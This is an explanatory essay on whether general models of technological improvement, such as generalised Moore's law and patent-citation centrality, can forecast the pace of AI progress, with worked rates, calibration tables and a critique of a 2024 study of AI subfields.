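# Can general models of technological improvement forecast the pace of AI progress?

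## How a rate of technological improvement is measured and forecast

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict how fast a technology will become better or cheaper. Its best-known rule is Moore's law, Intel executive Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found similar regularity in products that have little to do with chips. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) traces the price of solar modules. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Hard disks also improved exponentially, although their performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density. Does artificial intelligence (AI) also improve at a steady rate that an analyst can estimate in advance?

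Some technologies hardly improve. Farmer and Lafond found that the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend, while electricity from nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. A general forecasting method therefore has to distinguish fast-improving technologies from slow ones in advance.

### Performance and the exponential law

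Engineers describe progress with a performance measure, usually a useful output divided by something scarce, such as money or volume. For piston engines it can be watts per dollar. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) lists 22 such data points for engines between 1896 and 1971 and calculates an improvement rate of 7.12% a year. The same paper draws on a collection of 71 measures for 28 technologies, in which output per dollar and output per unit of volume improved at similar rates.

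Each of those 28 technologies is a technology domain, a set of inventions that perform one function using one body of knowledge. Optical telecommunication is a domain, but communication as a whole is too broad to be one. To measure long-run rates, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, count only the record-breaking performances in a domain as a whole and ignore the history of single firms, components and product generations. This matters because individual products often follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Singh et al. interpret the evidence as showing that these curves are short stretches of a longer trend that does not flatten.

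That longer trend has a simple form:

$$Q(t) = Q_0\, e^{k(t - t_0)}$$

Here Q₀ is performance in the starting year t₀, Q(t) is performance in year t, and k is the improvement rate. Plotting the logarithm of performance against the year gives a straight line whose slope is k. Farmer and Lafond write the law for cost instead, with a negative exponent when the technology gets cheaper. For a measure such as watts per dollar, the rates in the two versions have the same size but opposite signs. The solar prices above give an average k of about 0.14 over 57 years, compared with roughly 0.10 since 1980.

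Singh and colleagues use the term "generalised Moore's law" for the general finding that domains improve exponentially, each at its own roughly constant k. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports measured values from 3.1% to 65% a year. Prices deviate from the trend, and Farmer and Lafond model them as a random walk with drift, in which each year's shock has a permanent effect on the price. They also note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over very long spans, so a constant k may be a fair approximation only for periods of fifty years or less.

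### Doubling times, and two meanings of "percent per year"

Performance doubles when e^(kT) = 2, so the doubling time T is 0.693/k years, or about 8.3/k months. At k = 0.35, performance doubles every 1.98 years, which is Moore's law. At k = 1.2, it doubles every 6.9 months. Over five years, k = 0.35 multiplies performance by about 5.8 and k = 1.2 multiplies it by about 400, so a modest error in k produces a very large error in a long forecast.

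Published rates are usually given in "percent per year", which can mean two things. A continuous rate of 35% means k = 0.35, and because the growth compounds within the year, performance ends the year 42% higher. If performance instead ends the year 35% higher, k is only 0.30. Moore's law appears in both forms. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, an article on the work of Singh and colleagues, gives 36.5% for integrated chips in a chart caption and 42% in a quotation from Magee. The figures nearly agree if 36.5% is a continuous rate, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 44%.

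For slow technologies the distinction is trivial. For fast ones it can halve or double the answer, as four published figures show.

| Published figure | Doubling time if the figure is k | Doubling time if it is a yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1%, slowest measured domain | 22.4 years | 22.7 years |
| 36.5%, integrated chips | 23 months | 27 months |
| 65%, fastest measured domain | 13 months | 17 months |
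| 228.8%, fastest estimate from patents | 3.6 months | 7.0 months |

The last figure comes from Singh and colleagues, who label their rates "percentage change per annum" but define k in their equations as the exponent. The equations therefore suggest that the shorter doubling time is correct. Falling costs can also be reported in two ways. If a price drops by 10% in a year, a dollar buys about 11% more. The rate k is 0.105 in both cases, so converting all rates to k makes them easier to compare.

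### Four families of forecast

The simplest way to obtain k is to measure a technology's performance for decades, but few technologies have such records. Patents are a substitute. A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right to an invention in return for a public description of it. Patents also cite earlier patents on related work, and these citations form a network that covers almost every branch of engineering, including those without performance records.

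A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score AI systems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which is k = 1.8 or a halving every 4.6 months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so its growth rate is the sum of the two factors' rates.

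Forecasters have turned these materials into four kinds of prediction:

- Patent analysts estimate k from the centrality of a domain's patents, meaning how many citation paths run through them.
- Others extend a technology's own past costs or performance, either over calendar time or, under Wright's law, over cumulative production.
- Forecasts from computing power project the growth of training compute or effective compute and translate it into what AI will be able to do.
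- Benchmark forecasts extend the curve of AI systems' past results.

All four are alternatives to the most common method, asking experts. Farmer and Lafond would still use expert opinion alongside their formula, but they point out that its accuracy is hard to assess and that vested interests or herding can bias it. Their example is nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

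### What a fair test requires

Fitting an exponential to past data is easy, and a good fit is weak evidence that a forecasting method works. Testing whether a method that works for solar panels also works for AI requires a measurable outcome, a forecast fixed before the outcome is known, and a record of the same method's performance on a reference set of other technologies.

Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasting method by hindcasting. They forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at a past date, then compared the forecasts with what followed. They chose unit cost because they had data for it and could compare it across technologies. They needed many technologies because most of their series are short, often only 15 or 20 points, and a single short series cannot show whether a method is reliable or lucky. With 53, they could estimate how often errors of a given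 size occur. For solar modules, they put the chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price at roughly 5%.

Patent-based estimates of improvement rates are hardest to check for software, where they matter most for AI. Singh and colleagues calibrated their formula on 30 technologies with measured rates, whose patents make up less than 15% of the US total. They list software among the fields in which long performance records have rarely if ever existed, yet all 20 of the fastest-improving domains in their results are related to software.

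AI forecasters have begun to test their curves too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to four measures of AI capability and ranks the curves by how well they predict data withheld from the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This method is sounder than choosing the curve that looks best, but it uses only AI data, so it cannot show how often apparent accelerations in other technologies lasted.

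### AI has no equivalent of dollars per watt

Of these requirements, AI meets the need for a measurable outcome least well. A watt was the same unit in 1956 as in 2013, and halving a solar module's price per watt halves it for every buyer. The quality of an AI system has no such unit, and benchmark scores, the usual substitute, don't distinguish between models at either end of the scale. Ho and colleagues observe that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%.

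Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, show how much an estimate of k can depend on the unit of measurement. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%. If the interval between the two models is taken as two years, counting right answers gives k = 0.02, a doubling time of 32 years. Counting wrong answers, which fell from 13.6% to 9.8%, gives 0.16. Measuring the distance left to the practical ceiling, which fell from 6.6 points to 2.8, gives 0.43, faster than Moore's law.

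Combining many tests removes the floor and the ceiling, but the resulting scale has no fixed zero. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks into one index covering around 200 models. Their statistical model assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and it predicts scores from the difference between them. On this index the frontier advanced by about 0.6 units a year, as much as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But subtracting 100 from every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged while changing the ratios between capabilities, which an exponential rate depends on. For example, 149 is 17% more than 127, while 49 is 81% more than 27. A k calculated from such an index would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

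Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, denying that AI has even an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, a bend in a capability curve is weak evidence of a change of pace, because uneven units would produce one too. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* reaches a similar conclusion about most benchmarks but makes exceptions for measures that directly estimate something in the world, such as the profits AI agents earn, how much faster people work with AI help, and time horizons, which measure the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human.

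In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recently proposed comparing models across companies by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. The essay came with internal OpenAI measurements, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed dataset from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

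If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, those slopes are already values of k, and perplexity went from halving about every 32 years to halving every four and a half. Unlike benchmark scores, perplexity has a scale with a fixed meaning and a rate of improvement that anyone can calculate. But that rate only loosely tracks what users get from AI systems. During the slow period, from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models of 2025, AI systems went from chatting to writing working software.

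Part of the gap arises because the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which is perplexity on a logarithmic scale, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

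A forecaster can still test AI fairly by measuring something narrower than its overall quality that has a real unit, such as the price of a fixed amount of computation, the computation needed to reach a fixed score, or the hours of human work in a task. Each measure has its own rate of improvement, k, and one rate can be steady while another accelerates.

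## The patent citation method and the thirty technologies it was built on

Patents record which inventions built on which, but not how good the inventions were. The link between patents and improvement rates is therefore estimated entirely from technologies whose progress someone has measured.

### The first formula and its weaknesses

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, started from 28 technology domains whose improvement rates (k) they already knew. They computed ten statistics for each domain's patents and checked which ones rose with k. The best predictor was the average number of citations a patent receives in its first three years, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. Domains with newer patents also improved faster. The number of patents, a rough measure of inventive effort, had a correlation of only 0.33, which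 could be chance. The correlations were weaker still for the share of citations to scientific literature (0.20) and for a measure of how much a domain drew on other domains (0.11).

Early citations and publication dates together accounted for 64% of the variation in k:

$$k = 0.0155\,Y + 0.141\,C - 31.197$$

Y is the average publication year of the domain's patents, and C is the average number of citations within three years. The coefficients come from Benson and Magee (2016), *Correction*. The original article rounded the first one to 0.02, which makes the result far too high because the formula multiplies it by Y, a number near 2,000. For the sample averages of Y = 2000.7 and C = 2.96, the corrected formula gives k = 0.23, which is also the average of the measured rates. The original coefficients give 9.3, which would mean a doubling every 27 days.

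Even with the right coefficients, the formula is unreliable. Moving a domain's average publication date ten years later raises its estimated k by 0.155, even if nothing else changes. Because the formula is linear, it can also return a negative rate for a technology that is improving. Citation counts also depend on habit, since patents in some fields and periods cite far more earlier work than in others. Benson and Magee argued that important and quickly adopted inventions cause both the citations and the progress, rather than citations causing progress. If so, a change in citation habits can change the estimate without making the technology improve any faster.

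In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) therefore looked for a predictor that such changes would affect less. They chose centrality, which Singh and colleagues then used to estimate improvement rates for almost the whole US patent system.

### From a list of patents to a centrality score

The analyst first has to decide which patents belong to a technology. Keyword searches miss patents that use different words and pick up irrelevant ones. US patents carry codes from two classification systems, one American and one international, and the classification overlap method keeps only patents that fall into a chosen class of each. The milling machine set, for example, contains the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C. The sets range from 154 patents for flywheels to 149,491 for integrated circuit processors.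 *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reports that the share of relevant patents in a set ranges from 67% for electrical telecommunication to 97% for fuel cells.

The method then measures how central each patent is by multiplying the number of citation paths that lead back to earlier patents by the number that lead forward to later ones. A patent with three paths back and four forward scores 12. Direct citations matter less than in the 2015 formula. A patent cited by only two later patents can still score highly if hundreds of others build on those two.

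Raw scores of this kind are not comparable, because older patents have had more time to acquire forward paths and the network itself keeps growing. Mariani, Medo and Lafond ran into the same difficulty with a different problem in *Early identification of important patents*. They used US citations from 1926 to 2010 to try to identify historically significant patents soon after issue, and they needed a centrality measure corrected for age because raw citation counts were not enough.

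Triulzi and colleagues make two corrections. First, they shuffle the citations to produce 1,000 randomised versions of the network, and calculate how many standard deviations each patent's real centrality lies above or below its average in the shuffled versions. A patent gains little from being in a field that cites heavily, because that tends to make it central in the shuffled networks too. They then rank each patent's score among patents of the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.9 means a higher score than 90% of that year's patents. They average the ranks of a domain's patents to get its mean centrality, X.

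*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives the averages with and without the shuffling. Magnetic information storage, which includes hard disks, has a mean rank of 0.601 without the shuffling and 0.506 with it. The mean rank for genome sequencing rises with shuffling, from 0.305 to 0.380. Differences of this size change k by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.8 in the formula that follows.

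### The formula and its limits

The regression converts mean centrality into an improvement rate:

$$k = e^{6.22X - 4.97} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

X is the average rank of the domain's own patents, measured three years after filing. A regression on the thirty domains that Triulzi and Magee publish reproduces 6.22 and −4.97 with this version of X. The second factor is a correction needed because the regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of k. Converting the logarithm back into a rate gives the median of the likely rates, which is lower than their average, and multiplying by the second factor gives the average. σ² is the variance of the thirty technologies around the line, about 0.38, so the correction raises every estimate by about a fifth.

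At X = 0.5, the middle of the scale, the exponent is 3.11 − 4.97 = −1.86, so k is about 0.16 and performance doubles every 4.4 years. With the correction, k is 0.19 and the doubling time is 3.7 years. At X = 1, the exponent is 1.25 and k is about 3.5, or 4.2 with the correction, so performance doubles about every two months. An increase of 0.1 in X multiplies k by 1.86 anywhere on the scale, so a small error in centrality produces a large error in the rate.

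The following limits are inferred from the formula and are not published findings. No technology can receive a rate above about 4.2, because no rank can exceed 1. In practice the maximum is lower, since a domain could reach X = 1 only if every one of its patents ranked at the very top of its year. The lowest possible rate is about 0.008, at X = 0, so the formula can never estimate that a technology is standing still or getting worse, as has happened with the price of coal and the cost of nuclear electricity.

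A more serious consequence of the yearly ranking is that the method cannot detect an acceleration that all domains share. If inventors in every field began to work twice as fast, each patent would keep its place relative to the others of its year, the ranks would still run from 0 to 1, and the estimated rates would not change. The method can detect one domain moving ahead of the rest, but if AI tools sped up invention everywhere at once, patent centrality would not show it.

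### Thirty technologies and their errors

The calibration set has thirty domains, the original 28 plus permanent magnets and hybrid corn. Triulzi and Magee list 398 performance measurements for them, from watts per kilogram for electric motors to base pairs per dollar for genome sequencing. 3D printing and fuel cells have only five data points each, and milling machines six. The patents run from 1976 to 2015, but several performance series end long before 2015. The aircraft series stops in 1975, so the regression matches aircraft progress before 1976 with patents granted afterwards. That is reasonable only if a technology improves at roughly the same rate for many decades, and long cost records give more evidence on whether it does.

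To choose a predictor, Triulzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted a regression to a random half of the domains and used it to predict the improvement rates of the other half. They did this for every candidate statistic and with patent data ending in different years. Centrality predicted best, and its performance depended least on which domains were in the first half. On the full set, it accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. The 2015 formula accounted for the same share but used two variables.

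This is a better test than a good fit to past data, because each prediction concerns technologies that were not used to fit that regression. The test is still limited because both halves come from the same thirty domains, which were included because somebody had recorded their performance. Benson and Magee also simulated the uncertainty in their measured rates and concluded that even a perfect theory would explain only 80 to 84% of the variation.

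The published pairs of rates show how wrong a single estimate is likely to be, which the 64% figure does not. The table gives ten of the thirty pairs. The estimates come from a variant of X that averages the centrality of the patents a domain cites instead of the domain's own patents.

| Domain | Measured k | Estimated k | Estimated ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
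| Wireless telecommunication | 0.504 | 0.425 | 0.8 |
| Integrated circuit processors | 0.363 | 0.436 | 1.2 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 3.1 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 0.4 |
| Aircraft | 0.122 | 0.059 | 0.5 |
| Solar panels | 0.095 | 0.161 | 1.7 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 | 3.7 |
| Milling machines | 0.034 | 0.042 | 1.2 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 | 4.0 |

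Of the thirty estimates, 21 are within a factor of two of the measured rate. A 95% prediction interval, based on the scatter of all thirty, extends by a factor of about 3.5 in each direction. For a technology with a central estimate of 0.35, the pace of Moore's law, the interval runs from 0.10 to about 1.2, so performance might double every seven years or every seven months. The method can distinguish slow technologies, such as milling machines, from fast ones, such as microchips, but it can't reliably distinguish fast technologies from very fast ones.

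### Hybrid corn

Barry and colleagues tried the method on a very different technology, hybrid corn, which was not among the original 28 domains and joined the calibration set only afterwards. Corn patents are unusual because they often give the invention's yield in bushels per acre, next to the yields of rival varieties grown in the same trial. The team copied these figures by hand from 70 patents and added results from state field trials in Illinois, Kentucky and Ohio. To separate the effect of better seed from that of better weather, they also compared the top variety in a region with one that growers had planted there for several years in a row.

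Yields improved by 1.2 to 2.4% a year (k = 0.012 to 0.024), depending on the source, which means they would take between 58 and 29 years to double. Part of the spread reflects real differences between places, since the weather-corrected rate was 1.3% a year in northern Illinois and 2.4% in the western part of central Illinois.

The patent formulas then had to reproduce the measured rate of improvement in corn. The 2015 formula failed. For hybrids whose patent applications dated from 2005 or earlier, it gave a rate of −0.015, which would mean that corn was getting worse. An early centrality model, which had a second term for the growth in the number of highly cited patents, gave 0.015, inside the measured range. But with applications up to 2013, the same model gave 28.5, a rate at which yields would double every nine days.

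In the meantime, patent applications for hybrid corn had risen from about 50 a year to about 200 after 2008, and the average corn patent had gone from citing two earlier patents before 1998 to citing nine after 2003. Two companies, Pioneer and Monsanto, had come to hold 75% of the patents. Of the citations to Pioneer patents on varieties in the Kentucky trials, 84% came from other Pioneer patents. Most of the absurd estimate must have come from the growth term, because even a centrality of 1 would have produced only 0.45 without it. The 2020 method dropped that term.

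Barry and colleagues conclude that the centrality model is valid when the patent data are free of such disturbances. The evidence for this is weak because the correct rate was already known from the field trials. Without the trials, an analyst would have had little reason to prefer 0.015 to a rate such as 0.16, which the same model gave for the combined hybrid and inbred patents up to 2013.

The corn patents also allow a more direct check on citations. Higher-yielding varieties received more citations overall after adjusting for application year, but not in their first three years. In one version of the analysis, the relationship between yield and early citations was negative, although early citations had been the strongest predictor in 2015.

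Corn has a surprising amount of influence on the calibration. Its X of 0.173 is by far the lowest of the thirty technologies, and it is also the slowest to improve. Repeating the regression without corn cuts the share of variance explained by about ten percentage points and flattens the curve. The estimates for domains near X = 0.9 then fall by almost a fifth, so the estimated rate for the fastest software depends partly on corn yield data.

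### Why central patents might go with fast progress

Singh and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the correlation across the thirty technologies, either of which would make it more convincing if true. Fast-improving fields may benefit more from advances made elsewhere, an effect economists call spillover. Their products may also consist of parts that engineers can improve separately.

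Spillovers are common. Benson and Magee report that about 90% of the citations in a domain's patents are to patents outside it, and they compare the world's stock of inventions to a rising sea that lifts every technology. But if that stock is equally available to all, it can't by itself explain why some technologies improve faster. Consistent with this, they found that domains that drew more on other fields did not improve faster. The difference would have to lie in how well each technology can use what the others produce.

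Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, turned this idea into a model that begins with a pool of operating ideas that inventors in any field can use. For example, a thin strand of glass that traps light by reflection is useful in telecommunication, microscopy and fingerprinting. In each time step every idea has on average one chance to combine with another, and a fraction P of these attempts succeeds. A pool of N ideas therefore gains PN/2 new ideas from N/2 attempts, and grows exponentially at the rate K = ln(1 + P/2). With P = 0.25 the formula gives 0.118 per step, and a simulation that began with ten ideas grew at 0.116. Without new basic ideas the pool would eventually run out of useful combinations, but in the model science keeps adding them, and better instruments in turn keep science advancing.

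Each domain converts the common growth rate K into its own improvement rate:

$$k = \frac{A}{d}\,K$$

Here d is the number of components that a change in one component affects, counting the component itself. A measures how strongly performance responds to a design feature such as size. If two technologies have the same A, but a change affects one component in the first and four in the second, the second improves a quarter as fast. An idea that makes one part better often makes others worse, and engineers can use it only if the product as a whole improves.

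This would explain why microchips improve faster than engines. A chip processes information at low power, and its designers can isolate the parts from each other. An engine or a generator has to transmit power efficiently, so its parts must be matched to each other, and its waste heat affects nearby parts. Weight and space limits also push designers to use one component for several functions.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the claim on 27 domains. Basnet and an intern read 60 patents closely and collected 30 words that seemed to signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent" and "undesirable". Basnet and Magee then cut the list to six words and counted how often these appeared in each domain's patents. As the model predicts, the improvement rate was positively correlated with the inverse of the count. The correlation was 0.56,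 which corresponds to roughly a third of the variation. The word count is a crude measure of conflicts between parts, though, because "problem" in a patent may also refer to a slow scanner or smuggled luggage.

The model also shows that the yearly ranking misses changes that affect every domain equally. If inventors became better at combining ideas, P would rise, K would rise with it, and every domain's k would increase in the same proportion, leaving the ranks unchanged.

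### 1,757 domains, with software at the top

Singh and colleagues extended the overlap method from thirty technologies to 1,757 domains, which together contain about 97% of US patents. The slowest-improving domain is mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal, at an estimated 1.9% a year, a doubling every 36 years. The fastest, at an estimated 228.8% a year, is network management for client-server applications, in which many computers request services from a central one. Large domains do not improve noticeably faster than small ones, which agrees with the earlier finding that patent counts predict little.

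Software domains dominate the top of the list, which is plausible given the explanations above. Software has no waste heat to remove and no weight limit, and programmers can often replace one module without touching the rest. But these advantages don't establish how fast software improves, and the published estimates go far beyond the data behind them. The fastest measured rate among the thirty technologies is 0.651, for optical telecommunication. An estimate of 2.288 is three and a half times as high and implies a centrality of about 0.9, while no technology in the calibration set has a centrality above 0.763. Estimates of k above roughly 0.8 to 1 come from extending the curve past its last data point.

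Missing patents may also matter more for software. Companies keep some inventions secret and cannot patent others. Benson and Magee judged this a small source of error for their 28 domains, but most of those are physical devices. There are almost no measured performance series for software, so it is hard to check whether the error is small there too.

The closest substitute is electronic computation, measured in calculations per second from 1943 to 2007. Its patents are the most central of the thirty, and it is the only calibration domain with a centrality above 0.65. The method estimates a k of 1.02, a doubling every eight months, but the measured rate is 0.33, a doubling about every two years. One case can't establish that the formula overestimates every domain with high centrality, but it is the only measurement available in that range.

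## The patent citation method applied to AI

*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) applies the centrality formula to AI, one subfield at a time. Magee had helped develop the method. The patent data end in September 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the estimates can be tested against later events. The interpretation is less independent of those events, because the journal accepted the article in March 2024 and the final text discusses ChatGPT.

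### Finding 19,978 AI patents

Patent offices have no single class for AI. A patent on software that reads X-rays may be classified with medical patents, and many AI techniques have no class of their own. The team first tried a search scheme from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Many of the most central patents it returned had little to do with their assigned subfield. This is a serious problem for the method because a few irrelevant patents with high ranks can raise the average of a small group.

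They switched to a stricter rule from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A patent counts as AI if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It belongs to a listed AI class of the international classification.
- It belongs to a listed class of a newer system, the Cooperative Patent Classification, and contains a listed keyword.
- It contains three listed keywords, whatever its class.

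The team searched for keywords only in each patent's abstract and claims (the part that defines what the patent protects), because many patents named an AI technique as background without using it. This left 19,978 patents in a network of more than six million.

The keywords also sorted the patents into subfields. Some subfields are techniques, such as deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and logic programming, which encodes rules of inference. Others are applications, such as computer vision and robotics. A patent can belong to several subfields.

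Recent patents have had little time to attract citations, so scoring the AI patents by their own centrality would have forced the team to drop everything filed after 2017. They instead averaged the centrality of the older patents that each AI patent cites. The disadvantage is that the estimate depends on the inventions a subfield builds on, many of which are not AI. A patent on an unremarkable language program scores high if it cites central computing patents.

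### The estimated rates

The table gives fourteen of the published rates. The last column shows the range for each rate using the 95% interval found for the thirty calibration technologies, a factor of about 3.5 in each direction.

| Subfield | Kind | Estimated k | Doubling time | 95% interval for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | application | 1.96 | 4.2 months | 0.56–6.9 |
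| Predictive analytics | application | 1.38 | 6.0 months | 0.39–4.8 |
| Dialogue | application | 1.20 | 6.9 months | 0.34–4.2 |
| Sentiment analysis | application | 1.15 | 7.2 months | 0.33–4.0 |
| Rule-based machine learning | technique | 0.92 | 9.0 months | 0.26–3.2 |
| Multi-task learning | technique | 0.86 | 9.7 months | 0.25–3.0 |
| Logic programming | technique | 0.73 | 11 months | 0.21–2.6 |
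| Speech processing | application | 0.72 | 12 months | 0.21–2.5 |
| Meta-learning | technique | 0.69 | 12 months | 0.20–2.4 |
| Semi-supervised learning | technique | 0.65 | 13 months | 0.19–2.3 |
| Robotics | application | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.17–2.1 |
| Computer vision | application | 0.47 | 18 months | 0.13–1.6 |
| Signal separation | application | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 0.08–0.95 |
| Brain–computer interfaces | application | 0.10 | 6.9 years | 0.03–0.35 |

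Neural networks and deep learning came out below the average for techniques and below semi-supervised learning's 0.65. Rezazadegan and colleagues called this perhaps their most striking result.

The team offered explanations for much of the ranking. Text is simpler data than speech, and speech is simpler than images, which would explain why language subfields lead and computer vision trails. Robots have interacting physical parts and are expensive to develop. Research on brain–computer interfaces needs experiments on live mammals. These explanations are plausible, but the team came up with them after seeing the ranking.

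The estimated improvement rate for AI as a whole ranked second to optical telecommunication among the thirty reference technologies. This ranking compares AI's estimate with the measured rates of the other technologies. AI's estimate must therefore lie between the measured rates of optical telecommunication (0.651) and wireless telecommunication (0.504), the next highest, which means a doubling every 13 to 17 months. The formula itself gives optical telecommunication only 0.375. If all the technologies were ranked by the formula's estimates, electronic computation would lead with 1.02 and AI would come second or third.

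### Two mismatches in the formula, and rates beyond its range

Rezazadegan and colleagues used the centrality of cited patents as their input, but the coefficients they print, 6.22 and −4.97, come from a regression on the centrality of a domain's own patents. Repeating the regression on the centrality of cited patents, with the data that Triulzi and Magee published, gives 6.16 and −5.02. The printed coefficients therefore make the AI rates 8 to 11% too high.

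The AI study also makes the correction factor at the end of the formula, e^(σ²/2), too small. In the original method, σ comes from the scatter around the fitted line, and the factor adds about 20% to every estimate. The AI study instead defines σ as the standard deviation of centrality within a single subfield. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083, so the factor adds only 4%, and the resulting rates are about 13% too low.

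The two mismatches nearly cancel, and both are negligible next to the uncertainty, which is a factor of 3.5 in each direction. They may not affect the published rates at all, because the team ran a slightly modified version of the original code, which may not match the printed formula.

The range of the data is a more serious limitation. A rate of 1.96 implies a mean centrality of roughly 0.9. In the cited-patent version, the highest value among the thirty technologies is 0.782, for electronic computation, and the next is 0.675. The four fastest AI applications all lie beyond 0.782, and language generation's estimated rate is three times the fastest rate measured for the calibration set. Rule-based machine learning and multi-task learning fall just inside the range, where electronic computation is the only nearby calibration technology.

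If the formula overestimated the improvement rate of language generation about threefold, as it did for electronic computation, the actual rate would be about 0.63 and the doubling time would be about 13 months instead of four. Language generation would still be improving quickly, at a rate close to that of optical telecommunication.

### Language generation did surge

The most important prediction about the order of the applications was right. Language generation ranked first in patent data that end before ChatGPT's release, and systems that write text then became the most prominent form of AI.

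Patent counts would have given a different ranking. WIPO had found computer vision in 49% of all AI patents, but the centrality method placed it well below the language subfields. Rezazadegan and colleagues make the same point with magnetic resonance imaging, which has 1,769 patents in their data, and wind turbines, which have 2,493. The measured improvement rate is 0.475 for magnetic resonance imaging and 0.092 for wind turbines, and most of the wind patents have low centrality.

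Nobody can directly check the estimate of k = 1.96. It implies that performance would grow about 18,000-fold in five years, but we have no unit in which one paragraph of text is 18,000 times better than another. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls at a similar rate, k = 1.8. That rate describes reaching a fixed level of capability, though, and a method could come to need much less compute without its best results improving at the same rate.

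The team's evidence for the language result is weak. They wrote that a recent "flurry of activity" in generative AI validates the high estimate, although they had earlier objected to studies that treat activity as progress. The spread of ChatGPT is better evidence because it shows that the technology became useful to many people, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 1.96 or 0.6.

### Deep learning was supposed to fall behind

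The ranking of techniques was much less accurate. The team expected several techniques to improve faster than deep learning and perhaps to become more important. They recommended that deep learning research borrow from those techniques, especially rule-based machine learning, which learns many local rules from data instead of fitting one model to the whole dataset. But the surge in language generation came from large neural networks. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* attributes recent advances largely to big technology companies that developed or deployed deep learning at scale.

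Some of the techniques with high ratings proved important, but as part of deep learning. Multi-task learning trains one model on several problems at once, and semi-supervised learning uses unlabelled data. Large language models do both to some extent, since they learn from raw text and can then translate, summarise or write code. The team's overlap analysis already showed that neural network patents shared much with multi-task learning. These techniques never really competed with deep learning, so their success doesn't contradict the ranking. Rule-based machine learning and logic programming did compete with it, but neither replaced it.

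This failure alone can't refute the formula, but it does show that the estimates were too uncertain to support advice on which techniques deserve investment. If the errors for two subfields are independent and as large as those for the calibration technologies, a technique with an estimate of 0.92 has about a two-in-three chance of truly improving faster than one at 0.65, and a chance of nearly four in five against one at 0.47. Deep learning's estimate was somewhere below 0.65. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get such comparisons wrong fairly often.

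### The reasons for doubting deep learning

Besides using centrality, the researchers collected other authors' arguments for expecting deep learning to slow down. Some of these arguments have held up better than others.

The most important concern was computing power. Deep learning's demand for computation was growing far faster than the power of computers, and the team doubted that developers could keep making up the difference by running more processors in parallel. They cited an analysis by Thompson and others of how much more computation better models need. In statistical theory, making a model *m* times better takes at least *m*² times as much data. Because deep learning models have more adjustable parameters than data points, the computation needed should grow by a factor of at least *m*⁴. In practice it grew as *m*⁹, so making a model twice as good would take 512 times as much computation.

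AI did need much more computation, which helps to explain why large companies came to lead the field. But most of the capability measures that Epoch AI tested have accelerated, rather than slowing as expected. One reason is that the *m*⁹ rule describes how much computation an improvement takes with a given set of methods, and the methods were improving too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed sixfold each year. At that rate, better methods alone would offset a 512-fold increase in about three and a half years. Developers also spent more on computation, so they didn't have to wait that long.

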